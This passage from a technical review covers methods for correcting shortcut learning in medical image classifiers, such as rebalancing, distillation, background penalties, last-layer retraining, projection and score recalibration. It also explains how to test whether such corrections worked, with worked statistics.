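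The more elaborate methods had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans, where distance correlation with rebalancing scored 0.98 and rebalancing alone scored 0.90. Rebalancing alone also varied much more between runs. On the ordinary test set, which contained no filtered images, every method scored 0.98 or 0.99, including standard training, so a developer who used only that test would have seen no sign of a problem. The digit scores were closer together, at 0.88 for standard training, 0.97 for rebalancing and 0.98 for the best methods.

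Methods with similar scores differed widely in how much shortcut information remained in their features. Rebalancing alone and rebalancing with distance correlation scored almost equally on effusion, but sex could still be predicted from the features 67% of the time after the first and only 54% after the second. On the retinal scans, MMD with rebalancing scored well, at 0.93, although the filter could be identified from its features 96% of the time. Brown and colleagues' results for age suggest that leftover information does no harm while the final layer ignores it. It could matter if a hospital retrained that layer on its own unbalanced data.

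Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the link between shortcut and label in the training data while keeping the inverted test the same. For digits, correction brought no substantial gain until more than 85% of the images with the shortcut were positive. The gain was 0.05 to 0.10 at 95% and up to 0.30 at 98%. For drusen, gains appeared at about 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. For effusion, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Developers therefore cannot use a single threshold to decide when a correlation is weak enough to ignore. Adversarial training without rebalancing got worse on effusion above 90%, which fits the conflict between removing information about sex and keeping the signs of disease.

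The researchers created these strong correlations by subsampling, and such correlations are not typical of the original datasets. The retinal filter was entirely artificial. The researchers defend the 95% figure by pointing to a widely used COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Their results are most relevant to pooled data of that kind. They controlled only one shortcut at a time.

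Developers may choose between the best methods based on training time. On the effusion data, standard training took 6 minutes, distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes, and MINE took 52 minutes. On the digit data, distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes and MINE took more than 8 hours. A developer with labels for the shortcut and enough misaligned cases could start with rebalancing, then add distance correlation if performance still drops on an inverted test.

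### Learning from a clean teacher

*Knowledge distillation* trains one network, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers originally used it to make small copies of large networks. Boland and colleagues use it to correct shortcuts by training the teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut. The student trains on the large contaminated set, but its objective also penalises differences from the teacher:

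L = L_label + Σ_i D_KL(p_i, q_i)

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, to compare p_i and q_i, the probabilities of disease that the student and teacher predict at depth i in the network. D_KL is zero when the two predictions agree. The team attached small classifiers to a network's intermediate layers to get predictions from them.

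The intermediate layers matter because different shortcuts affect different depths of the network. When the team added faint random noise to one class of images, a standard network became overconfident in its earliest layers. Adding a small square instead affected mainly later layers. Matching only the final predictions worked much worse. With noise as the shortcut, it gave the student an AUROC of 0.61 on CheXpert, compared with about 0.69 for matching at several depths.

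The experiments covered pneumothorax in CheXpert and malignant lesions in ISIC 2017, a collection of skin images. The shortcut was either noise, a square in a fixed position, or a square in a random position. The teacher received 20% of the original training images, without the shortcut, and the student received the rest. The researchers tested the student on images from other sources, using MIMIC for pneumothorax and the skin collection Fitzpatrick17k for lesions. In the training data for these results, the shortcut was perfectly aligned with the label, so rebalancing and Group DRO could not have helped.

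| Shortcut in training data | MIMIC, standard | MIMIC, distilled | Fitzpatrick17k, standard | Fitzpatrick17k, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | – | 0.677 | – |
| Noise | 0.461 | 0.733 | 0.645 | 0.727 |
| Fixed square | 0.548 | 0.759 | 0.557 | 0.697 |
| Random square | 0.688 | 0.763 | 0.556 | 0.666 |

The distilled students performed as well as or slightly better than networks trained on data without the added shortcut. The pneumothorax result is more reliable because the MIMIC test set had 1,000 images, while the skin test set had only 138.

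The comparison with other methods is less convincing because only distillation had access to clean images. A fairer baseline would be a network trained on the clean 20% alone, or on the clean and contaminated images together, but the main comparisons include neither. Distillation's advantage also shrank when the shortcut was weaker. With a randomly placed square that was 75% aligned, Group DRO and distillation left almost the same gap in sensitivity on the skin images (0.057 and 0.063, respectively).

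A teacher trained on only 56 clean skin images still substantially reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut, although larger sets worked better. The images can also come from another hospital, but then the teacher needs more of them. A teacher trained on about 140 CheXpert images produced a better CheXpert student than one trained on about 400 MIMIC images.

The clean set does not always have to be free of shortcuts. When up to 15% of the teacher's positive images contained a randomly placed square, the student did about as well as before, but noise or a square in a fixed position visibly hurt its performance at 5%. Boland and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on removing the most obvious features, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

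All the shortcuts in these tests were artificial. The most realistic was a subtle change in brain shape in simulated MRI scans. Distillation made this shortcut less harmful but did not neutralise it. The CheXpert images without squares or noise may still have contained chest drains, so the scores on MIMIC do not show that the student could diagnose untreated patients.

### Penalising use of the background

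If the disease can appear only in a known region, a developer can penalise the model for using anything outside it. The penalty relies on a *saliency map*, or heatmap, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

ISNet, which Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) present in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, uses a kind of heatmap called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output for one class and works backwards to the pixels, dividing the output among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. The training objective is

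L = (1 − P) L_classification + P L_heatmap

where P, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The heatmap term grows when pixels outside the lungs contribute a lot compared with pixels inside. A second component keeps the contribution of the lungs within a normal range, so that the network cannot satisfy the penalty with an unstable or empty heatmap.

ISNet calculates a heatmap for every possible diagnosis, not just the predicted one. Otherwise, a mark in the background could still push the model towards COVID-19 by lowering the scores for pneumonia and healthy lungs. The extra heatmaps make training slower as the number of diagnoses grows, a problem that Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) address in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*.

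Training requires an outline of the lungs in each image, which a segmentation network can supply. The trained model does not need outlines for new images, which is a practical advantage over erasing the background. In the ISNet study, removing the segmentation step from a network trained on segmented lungs cut its average F1 score from 0.645 to 0.217.

The researchers trained networks on pooled X-rays in which different diagnoses came from different sources, then tested them on images from other places.

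| Method | COVID-19, external AUROC | Tuberculosis, external AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| Lungs segmented first | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| ISNet | 0.952 | 0.809 |

These gains are large, and ISNet's F1 score for tuberculosis was slightly lower than that of standard training on images from the original sources (0.974 against more than 0.985), as one would expect after removing a shortcut. But ignoring the background cannot explain the whole improvement. The network that received only segmented lungs could not use the background either, and it scored 0.12 lower than ISNet on COVID-19. Bassi and colleagues suggest that this network may have learned from the shape of the lung outline instead.

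An earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), gives reason for caution. It tested whether correcting a network's heatmaps also makes the network generalise better. In one experiment, networks learned to detect an enlarged heart from training data in which 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. The test set reversed those proportions. In the other experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was beam direction.

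They compared five corrections. The simplest shuffled the pixels outside the relevant region during training. Feature matching penalised differences between the features of the original and shuffled versions of each image, while an adversarial version trained a second network to tell the two apart. GradMask and the input-gradient penalty, also known as Right for the Right Reasons, acted directly on the heatmap. The overlap in the table is the area shared by the relevant region and the most influential pixels, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

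| Method | Enlarged heart, AUROC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Feature matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

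Models whose heatmaps overlapped more with the disease did not reliably make better predictions. For pneumonia, feature matching raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, yet its heatmaps overlapped less with the disease than the standard network's did. GradMask improved the overlap, but its predictions were still no better than guessing.

Some corrections reduced performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When site was unrelated to disease, standard training scored 0.93 at detecting an enlarged heart and feature matching scored 0.63. When beam direction was unrelated to pneumonia, the scores were 0.76 and 0.60. Standard training on balanced data also did far better than any correction on unbalanced data, although the test sets differed. A developer who can balance the data should probably do that before trying a penalty.

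The two studies are compatible. Both found the input-gradient penalty weak or inconsistent, and Bassi and colleagues argue that such gradients are too noisy in deep networks. Many of the shortcuts in pooled COVID-19 data are marks and body parts outside the lungs, whereas site and beam direction change the whole image, so a network can detect them inside the permitted region, where no background penalty applies. Viviano and colleagues also used only a few thousand training images and deliberately extreme reversals, so ISNet's external results are better evidence of what a penalty can do on pooled data.

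Despite ISNet's success, heatmaps are not a good test of whether a correction has worked, because a network trained to produce clean heatmaps will tend to produce them whatever it has learned about the disease. Its accuracy on misaligned cases and external images is better evidence.

### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

The methods differ in what a developer must supply, and in whether they can work when every training case is aligned.

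| Method | Shortcut label for each training image | Other requirement | Can work if all cases are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Protection against memorising | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Rebalancing if the link is strong | No |
| Feature splitting | Yes | Rebalancing for some measures | No |
| Distillation | No | A small set without the shortcut | Yes |
| Background penalty | No | An outline of the relevant region | Yes, if the shortcut lies outside it |

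Distillation and background penalties do not need shortcut labels, but someone still has to know enough to choose clean images or outline the right region. Without that knowledge, developers are left to infer the misaligned cases from how a standard model behaves. For example, *Just Train Twice* trains a model, finds the images it gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

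Li and colleagues propose a more detailed version called Neutralizing Spurious Features. They use a standard model to calculate the average features of each class. If the model relies on drains, a patient with an untreated pneumothorax will have features closer to the average healthy patient than to the average patient with pneumothorax. They classify such patients as misaligned and the rest of the class as aligned.

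It then averages each subgroup separately and takes the midpoint of the two averages, which estimates where the centre of the class would be if half of its patients had the shortcut. It learns to rescale each feature so that all patients in the class move towards that centre, which shrinks the features that vary with the shortcut. Finally, it trains a new classifier on equal numbers of patients from the two subgroups.

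On CheXpert, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 60.4% for Just Train Twice and 74.5% for Group DRO, which used group labels. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. The method therefore achieved most of Group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy without group labels, although the groups came from an existing benchmark and do not correspond to one known shortcut such as chest drains.

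It works only if the shortcut is strong. In a simplified mathematical model, Li and colleagues prove that their procedure separates the subgroups correctly when

(2ρ − 1)²B⁴ > 1

where ρ is the share of aligned cases and B is the strength of the shortcut in the features relative to the signs of disease. If 95% of cases are aligned, the shortcut needs to be only about 5% stronger than the signs of disease. If 75% are aligned, as in the drain example, it has to be about 41% stronger. Real data add another difficulty. A patient with a very faint pneumothorax may also resemble the healthy average, so the supposedly misaligned group can include cases that are simply hard to diagnose.

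A newer approach uses a language model to identify likely shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) breaks down the output of a chest X-ray encoder into 12,288 simpler features and keeps the 120 that best separate images with and without pneumothorax. The language model then scores how likely each of the 120 is to be spurious, without access to any drain labels. The highest-scoring features provide labels for each image that the correction can use in place of real ones.

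Most of these methods alter the encoder during training. As Kina and Petersen point out, this means they can't be used by the growing number of developers who train only a classifier on top of a frozen pretrained encoder.

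## Correcting the final layer or the scores

Developers who work with a frozen encoder can still change how a diagnosis uses the encoder's features. They can retrain the final layer, remove part of the features before that layer, or adjust the output scores.

### Retraining the final layer

*Deep feature reweighting* keeps the encoder from standard training and replaces only the final layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method. Its premise is that standard training learns the real signs of a class as well as the shortcut, but gives the shortcut too much weight.

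The developer passes a small balanced set of images through the frozen encoder and fits a new final layer, often a logistic regression, to the resulting features. A small set, such as the 200 X-rays left after undersampling in the earlier example, can be enough because the final layer has far fewer weights than the encoder.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on skin images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The shortcut was the coloured calibration patch that Nauta and colleagues had painted over, which again appeared only in benign training images. Their balanced set had 240 images. Since no malignant training images had patches, they pasted patches into malignant images to create that group.

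| Test images | Standard network correct | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network found many more cancers but also raised many more false alarms. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the original training images and half of the balanced set, so the new layer predicted cancer more often. On images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

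The figures for patched images are also odd, because a patch now makes both kinds of lesion easier to classify. All the patches on malignant images were pasted, while those on benign images were real. The new layer may have learned to recognise the pasting, which would be a new shortcut.

A final layer can only use the features the encoder passes to it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) therefore lets the new classifier also use features from earlier layers. On the skin image dataset HAM10000, most of the features the classifier selected still came from the deeper layers.

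### Learning the features from another disease

Deep feature reweighting needs balanced data for the final layer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried the reverse in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, training the encoder on a task without the shortcut and then fitting the final layer to data that still contained it.

The task was to detect congestive heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. In the training data for one experiment, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. Reweighting could not have corrected this, because there were no younger patients with heart failure or older patients without it to give more weight. Age and heart failure were not linked in the 111 test patients.

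The team used a DenseNet-121, a common network for chest X-rays. They started from weights learned on everyday photographs and trained all the layers on two public X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They then trained all the layers again to detect pneumonia in their own patients, among whom pneumonia was not associated with age. After that, they froze the encoder and trained only the last layer, which weighs 1,024 features, on the skewed heart-failure data.

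| Training before the heart-failure task | Layers trained on heart failure | AUROC for heart failure | AUROC of the same score for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | All | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Public X-rays | All | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Public X-rays | Final layer only | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Public X-rays, then pneumonia | Final layer only | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The full procedure raised AUROC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84. Some of that gain probably came from better general training on X-rays, since the model in the first row had none. Removing the age link from the training data did not significantly improve on standard training (p = 0.20), which also suggests that age was only part of the problem. The corrected score still followed age considerably, as the last column shows.

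In a second experiment, Jabbour and colleagues isolated the shortcut better by keeping the same training patients and changing only how strongly they blurred each image. When the most detectable blur matched the diagnosis perfectly, a network trained the standard way scored 0.53 and one trained with the transfer method scored 0.69. A network trained without the link between blur and diagnosis scored 0.82, so the transfer method recovered a little over half of the loss.

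The remedy depends on finding a related disease whose labels are not linked to the same shortcut. When the team also linked pneumonia strongly to the more detectable blurs, most of the benefit disappeared.

### Projecting out the shortcut

Another approach treats the shortcut as a direction in the space of features. If images with drains tend to have higher values of some features and lower values of others, that pattern defines a drain direction. *Projection* removes each image's variation along it:

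a′ = a − (h·a − m)h

Here a is the image's list of features, h is the direction (scaled to length 1), and h·a measures how far the image lies along h. The average of h·a over images without the shortcut is m. After the correction, every image has the value m along h.

Suppose the first of two features responds mostly to the lung, the second responds mostly to the drain, and the estimated direction is h = (0.6, 0.8). An image with features a = (2, 4) has h·a = 4.4. If m is 1.4, the correction subtracts 3h and leaves (0.2, 1.6). This reduces the drain feature by 60%, but it also reduces the lung feature by 90%.

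Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) included projection among several possible corrections in *Reveal to Revise*, a four-step cycle. The developer looks for suspicious patterns in what the network uses, then labels and locates the feature responsible, corrects the network, and tests it again. In hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, the first step showed that the network was using the lead letter "L" that marks the left side. The images show all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and its size indicates age.

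Projection itself changed accuracy little in that study. On skin images with a band-aid added, it raised one network's accuracy from 71.5% to 73.0% and lowered another's from 76.8% to 75.9%.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found larger effects, both good and bad, in a later study from the same line of work, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They added an artefact to some training images of one class, then tested accuracy on clean images and on images from every class with the artefact added. The artefact was a black circle resembling a microscope view in the skin lesion images, and extra brightness in the X-rays of enlarged hearts. VGG16 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer.

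| Network and task | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, projection | Clean, reactive projection | With artefact, uncorrected | With artefact, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| VGG16, X-ray | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50, skin | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, X-ray | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| ViT, skin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
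| ViT, X-ray | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

For VGG16 on skin images, plain projection more than doubled accuracy on images with the circle but halved it on clean ones. The direction also carried valid information, so removing it caused what Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. *Reactive projection* avoids most of this damage by correcting only images that seem to contain the artefact, judged by how far they lie along the direction. It kept nearly all the accuracy on clean images and did about as well as plain projection on images with the circle.

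Projection barely helped the vision transformers, even though a direction in the transformer's last layer picked out the brightened X-rays almost perfectly. Projection did work on electrocardiograms with static noise added to one lead, where it cut false alarms for an enlarged left ventricle from 43% to 2% on noisy recordings and left accuracy on clean ones at 0.96.

### Why the direction contains the disease

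When a shortcut and a disease are correlated, a shortcut direction estimated from all patients also includes part of the disease signal. A common estimate is the average features of images with the shortcut minus the average of those without. In the 400 X-rays, 75% of the patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. If the drain shifts the features by D and the disease shifts them by S, the difference between the averages is D + 0.5S. Projecting out this difference removes some of the disease signal along with the drain's.

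He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a better estimate of the overall difference cannot solve this. They analyse methods such as LEACE, which makes the two groups' averages equal while changing the features as little as possible.

An ideal score might average 0.8 for patients with pneumothorax and 0.2 for patients without it, whether or not they have a drain. In the 400 X-rays, it would still average 0.65 for patients with a drain and 0.35 for the rest, because more of the patients with a drain have pneumothorax. Making those two averages equal would have to either erase the difference in scores between patients with and without pneumothorax or make the score depend on the drain among patients with the same diagnosis.

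The alternative is to remove only the difference that drains make within each diagnosis, much as an audit measures detectability among patients with the same label. He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that does this and tested it on chest X-ray features from three frozen foundation models. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that ordinary LEACE had lost and left about as little drain information within each diagnosis. They aimed to keep a patient's treatment private when hospitals share features, so the results are only indirect evidence about diagnosing untreated patients.

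### Recalibrating the scores

Kina and Petersen correct the model's scores without changing its features or final layer. Standard training tends to *calibrate* a model within each group, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the frequencies observed in that group. A patient with a drain therefore gets a high score partly because most patients with drains in the training data had a pneumothorax. The correction replaces each group's prevalence with a common one.

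The formula follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds, where a probability r has odds of r/(1 − r). If the score r is calibrated within group g, and π_g is that group's prevalence, then

r/(1 − r) = E × π_g/(1 − π_g)

where E is the strength of the evidence in the image. Dividing by the group's prior odds isolates E, and multiplying by the odds for a common prevalence π* gives the corrected score r*:

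r*/(1 − r*) = r/(1 − r) × (1 − π_g)/π_g × π*/(1 − π*)

At a common prevalence of 0.5, the last factor is 1, so the correction simply divides each patient's odds by the group's prior odds.

| | Patient with a drain | Patient without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the group | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Original score | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Odds from the score | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Prior odds in the group | 3 | 0.33 |
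| Corrected odds | 0.5 | 2 |
| Corrected score | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The order of the two patients reverses. The first patient's score was high only because of the drain, and was low for a patient with a drain. The second patient's lungs looked suspicious enough to raise the probability well above the 25% typical of patients without drains.

The patients' order is the same whatever prevalence we apply to all of them, because changing it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The choice of prevalence matters if doctors will read the score as a probability. If 5% of the intended patients have a pneumothorax, the second patient's corrected score is about 0.10, not 0.67.

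Real scores are not perfectly calibrated, so Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible calibration curve to each group's validation images, weighting sick and healthy patients equally. These are the CheXpert results for a DenseNet trained on the skewed data and for two frozen foundation models with newly trained classifiers:

| Model | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
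|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |

The DenseNet's AUROC on misaligned cases rose from 0.23 to 0.73, while its AUROC on aligned cases fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Both changes are expected, because an increasing calibration curve cannot change the order of two patients with the same drain status and can only move one group's scores relative to the other's. The average of the two AUROCs rose from 0.61 to 0.73. On a balanced test set, where half of all comparisons are between patients with the same drain status, this raises overall AUROC by about 0.06.

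The correction went too far for the foundation models. They do better when the drain is misleading than when it is helpful, which means a drain now counts as evidence against a pneumothorax.

Recalibration outperformed deep feature reweighting in this study. With deep feature reweighting, which retrains the final layer, the DenseNet scored 0.81 on aligned cases and 0.45 on misaligned ones. Recalibration also performed best on a second dataset, SIIM-ACR. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 25 test images for each combination of drain and diagnosis. Each comparison used training and test images from a single source, so the results don't show how the correction would perform at another hospital.

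The greatest practical limit is that the hospital must know whether each new patient has a drain. If someone overlooked the drain of the first patient in the worked example, the correction would multiply the odds by 3 instead of dividing them, and the score would rise from 0.60 to 0.82. Automatic detection would help, but the drain detector that Kina and Petersen used to label CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of just 60 images. (They used only its most confident predictions, an option a hospital would not have for every patient.)

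Kina and Petersen also propose a correction that needs drain labels only during training. It penalises differences in average score between patients with and without drains, separately for the sick and the healthy. A developer can apply it to a classifier on a frozen encoder. With MedImageInsight, it scored 0.773 on aligned cases, better than recalibration, and 0.890 on misaligned cases, almost the same as recalibration.

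### Damaged features or misused ones

Kina and Petersen conclude that the shortcut mainly harms the final layer and leaves the features usable. Their DenseNet results partly support this. The network must still have distinguished sick from healthy patients after training on skewed data, or recalibration would not have worked. But the study did not include a DenseNet trained on balanced data, so it is unclear whether 0.73 is close to the best possible score or whether the shortcut kept the network from learning better features.

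Other evidence suggests that the features themselves are partly damaged. Le and colleagues found that some features in their skin network responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A final layer can keep or discard such a feature but cannot easily separate its two responses. This evidence comes from heatmaps of selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

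The type of network also matters. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues added a text label to training images of one class and then adjusted only the last layers. The best correction for a VGG-16 raised accuracy on images with the text from 19% to just 32%, and they concluded that changing the last layer was not enough. A similar correction raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 36% to 76%. In the heart-failure study, results generally got worse as Jabbour and colleagues let the skewed data change more of the encoder, which also suggests harm beyond the final layer.

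If a frozen encoder was not trained on the skewed data, that data cannot have damaged its features, so correcting the final layer or the scores is a sensible first step. If the encoder was trained on the skewed data, the developer can compare the correction with full retraining on balanced data. If retraining performs much better, that would suggest the features themselves need repair.

Both choices require enough misaligned cases to tune and compare the corrections. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested final-layer retraining, projection, Group DRO and two other methods on small, heavily skewed datasets. The most consistent method was training on images edited to change the suspected shortcut. But they found that choosing a model or the strength of a correction was unreliable with so few misaligned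 validation cases.

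## Testing whether the correction worked

Developers correct a model to make it rely less on a shortcut, hoping this will make it more accurate at new hospitals. Because a correction can reduce that reliance without improving accuracy, they need to test for each separately. Nauta and colleagues' retrained network, for instance, responded much less to coloured patches but did not clearly get better at diagnosing lesions.

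### What each test set can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set from the training hospitals | What the correction costs at home | Whether the model still uses the shortcut |
| Balanced or inverted test set | Whether reliance on the shortcut fell | Accuracy at a new hospital |
| Same images with the shortcut added or removed | How often the shortcut changes the answer | Whether the model diagnoses well otherwise |
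| External test set | Accuracy at that hospital | Why accuracy changed, and whether it would change the same way elsewhere |

A higher score on a balanced or inverted set could also mean the model has got better at recognising the disease. The gap between aligned and misaligned cases is a more specific measure of shortcut reliance, because better recognition should raise both scores. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a pair of test sets that make this gap as wide as possible. One has a printed symbol on every X-ray with the disease, and the other has it on every X-ray without the disease. A model that depends on the symbol should score very high on the first and very low on the second. It may also do badly on the original X-rays, which have no symbols, so those are worth testing too.

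A more direct test is to add the shortcut to an image and see whether the model's answer changes. *S²COPE* (2026) does this with the coloured patches in skin images. The researchers filtered out training images with patches, retrained a classifier on top of a frozen vision-language model, and pasted patches into malignant test images that the classifier had classified correctly. Adding a patch made it miss 74.9% of these cancers before the correction and 59.9% after. The classifier still relied heavily on patches after the correction, perhaps partly because the filter had missed about one in six of the images with patches.

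Any edit to an image can change a model's output, so this test needs a placebo, meaning a harmless edit of the same kind. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares each edit with a placebo, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. For a coloured patch, the placebo could be a patch of normal skin of the same size.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that external testing alone may fail to expose a model that relies on a shortcut, because the new hospital's data may contain the same shortcut. At such a hospital, a correction that worked as intended could even lower accuracy.

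### Designing the comparison

Suppose a developer corrects the 400 X-rays in the earlier example by undersampling, which leaves 200. If the corrected model performs differently from the original, the cause could be that drains no longer predict pneumothorax or that the training set is half the size. To separate these effects, the developer can train a control model on 200 images chosen at random from the original 400, with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

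| Model | Training images | Aligned cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 75% |
| Random removal | 200 | about 75% |
| Corrected | 200 | 50% |

The difference between the corrected model and the random-removal model is the effect of breaking the link with drains, while the difference from the original model is what the hospital would gain or lose. If the corrected model beats the control but not the original, the correction works but removes too much data, and the developer could try reweighting or collect more images. Other corrections need other controls. A developer who paints over drains could paint over random areas in a control set, and one who adds images from chosen patients could add the same number from random patients.

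Apart from the correction, everything should stay the same across versions, including the network design, the starting weights, the length of training and the number of settings the developer tries. The developer should also train each version several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of the correction. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) notes that DeLong's method, a standard test for differences in AUROC, misses the variation that comes from training on different subsets of the data.

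The results should cover aligned and misaligned cases separately at every site. The overall external AUROC could stay at 0.80 while falling from 0.90 to 0.82 on aligned cases and rising from 0.60 to 0.75 on misaligned ones, which may be what the developer wanted.

### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital acts on a threshold. Developers should also report sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) at the threshold the hospital will use, and they should fix that threshold before opening the test set. A correction can shift all the scores up or down. An upward shift means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and a downward shift does the reverse. The skin network with a retrained final layer found more cancers partly because its scores rose. Comparing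 the sensitivity of the original and corrected models at the same specificity shows whether the correction did more than shift the scores.

A correction can also narrow one gap between groups while widening another. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia model that raised more false alarms in women than in men. Balanced sampling and adversarial training narrowed that difference without harming overall performance, but sensitivity rose more in men, so the gap in sensitivity widened.

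Calibration matters if doctors read the score as a probability. Undersampling healthy patients until they are only as common as sick ones will inflate the predicted risks, so the developer has to adjust the predictions to the disease's prevalence among the patients the model is intended for.

One kind of miscalibration is normal after a successful correction. A model that ignores chest drains gives two patients with identical lungs the same probability of pneumothorax, even if only one has a drain. At a hospital where drains are still more common among patients with pneumothorax, that probability will be too low for patients with drains and too high for patients without them.

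### How many patients the comparison needs

Suppose a model scores an AUROC of 0.80 on 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the approximate standard error:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with and without the disease, and Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). In this example, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and the standard error is 0.022.

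If a corrected model scores 0.83 on a different set of 400 patients, the uncertainties of both scores affect the comparison. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.022, or 0.031. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.03 to 0.09, so the correction could have helped a lot or done harm.

Testing both models on the same patients reduces this uncertainty. If the sample contains many faint cases, both scores fall, and much of this shared error cancels out in the difference. The standard error of the difference becomes √(2(1 − r)) × SE, where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. The last column shows how many patients the developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03.

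| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for a gain of 0.03 | Patients needed in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (different patients) | 0.031 | −0.031 to 0.091 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | −0.013 to 0.073 | 850 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.057 | 340 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.011 to 0.049 | 170 |

A correction that reorders many patients will lower r, so a thorough correction may need a larger test set than a slight one. Testing subgroups also requires a larger test set. If only 100 of the 400 patients are misaligned, half of them with the disease, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 in that group is 0.045, twice as large as for all 400.

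Developers can use bootstrapping to calculate a paired 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two models. They sample the test patients with replacement, keeping all images from each patient together, then score both models on the sample and record the difference. After at least 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If developers also sample the training runs at random, the interval includes the variation between runs.

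### Choosing settings without restoring the shortcut

Every correction has settings, such as how strong to make a penalty or when to stop training. Choosing them by accuracy on ordinary validation data can undo the correction, because those data come from the training hospitals and contain the same shortcut. In the earlier example, a developer who kept the version with the highest validation accuracy would pick the drain rule (75%) over the lung rule (70%).

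Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on balanced validation data or in the worst-performing group, but they need enough cases where the shortcut points to the wrong label. If nobody has labelled which cases contain the shortcut, developers can set aside all the data from one hospital for validation.

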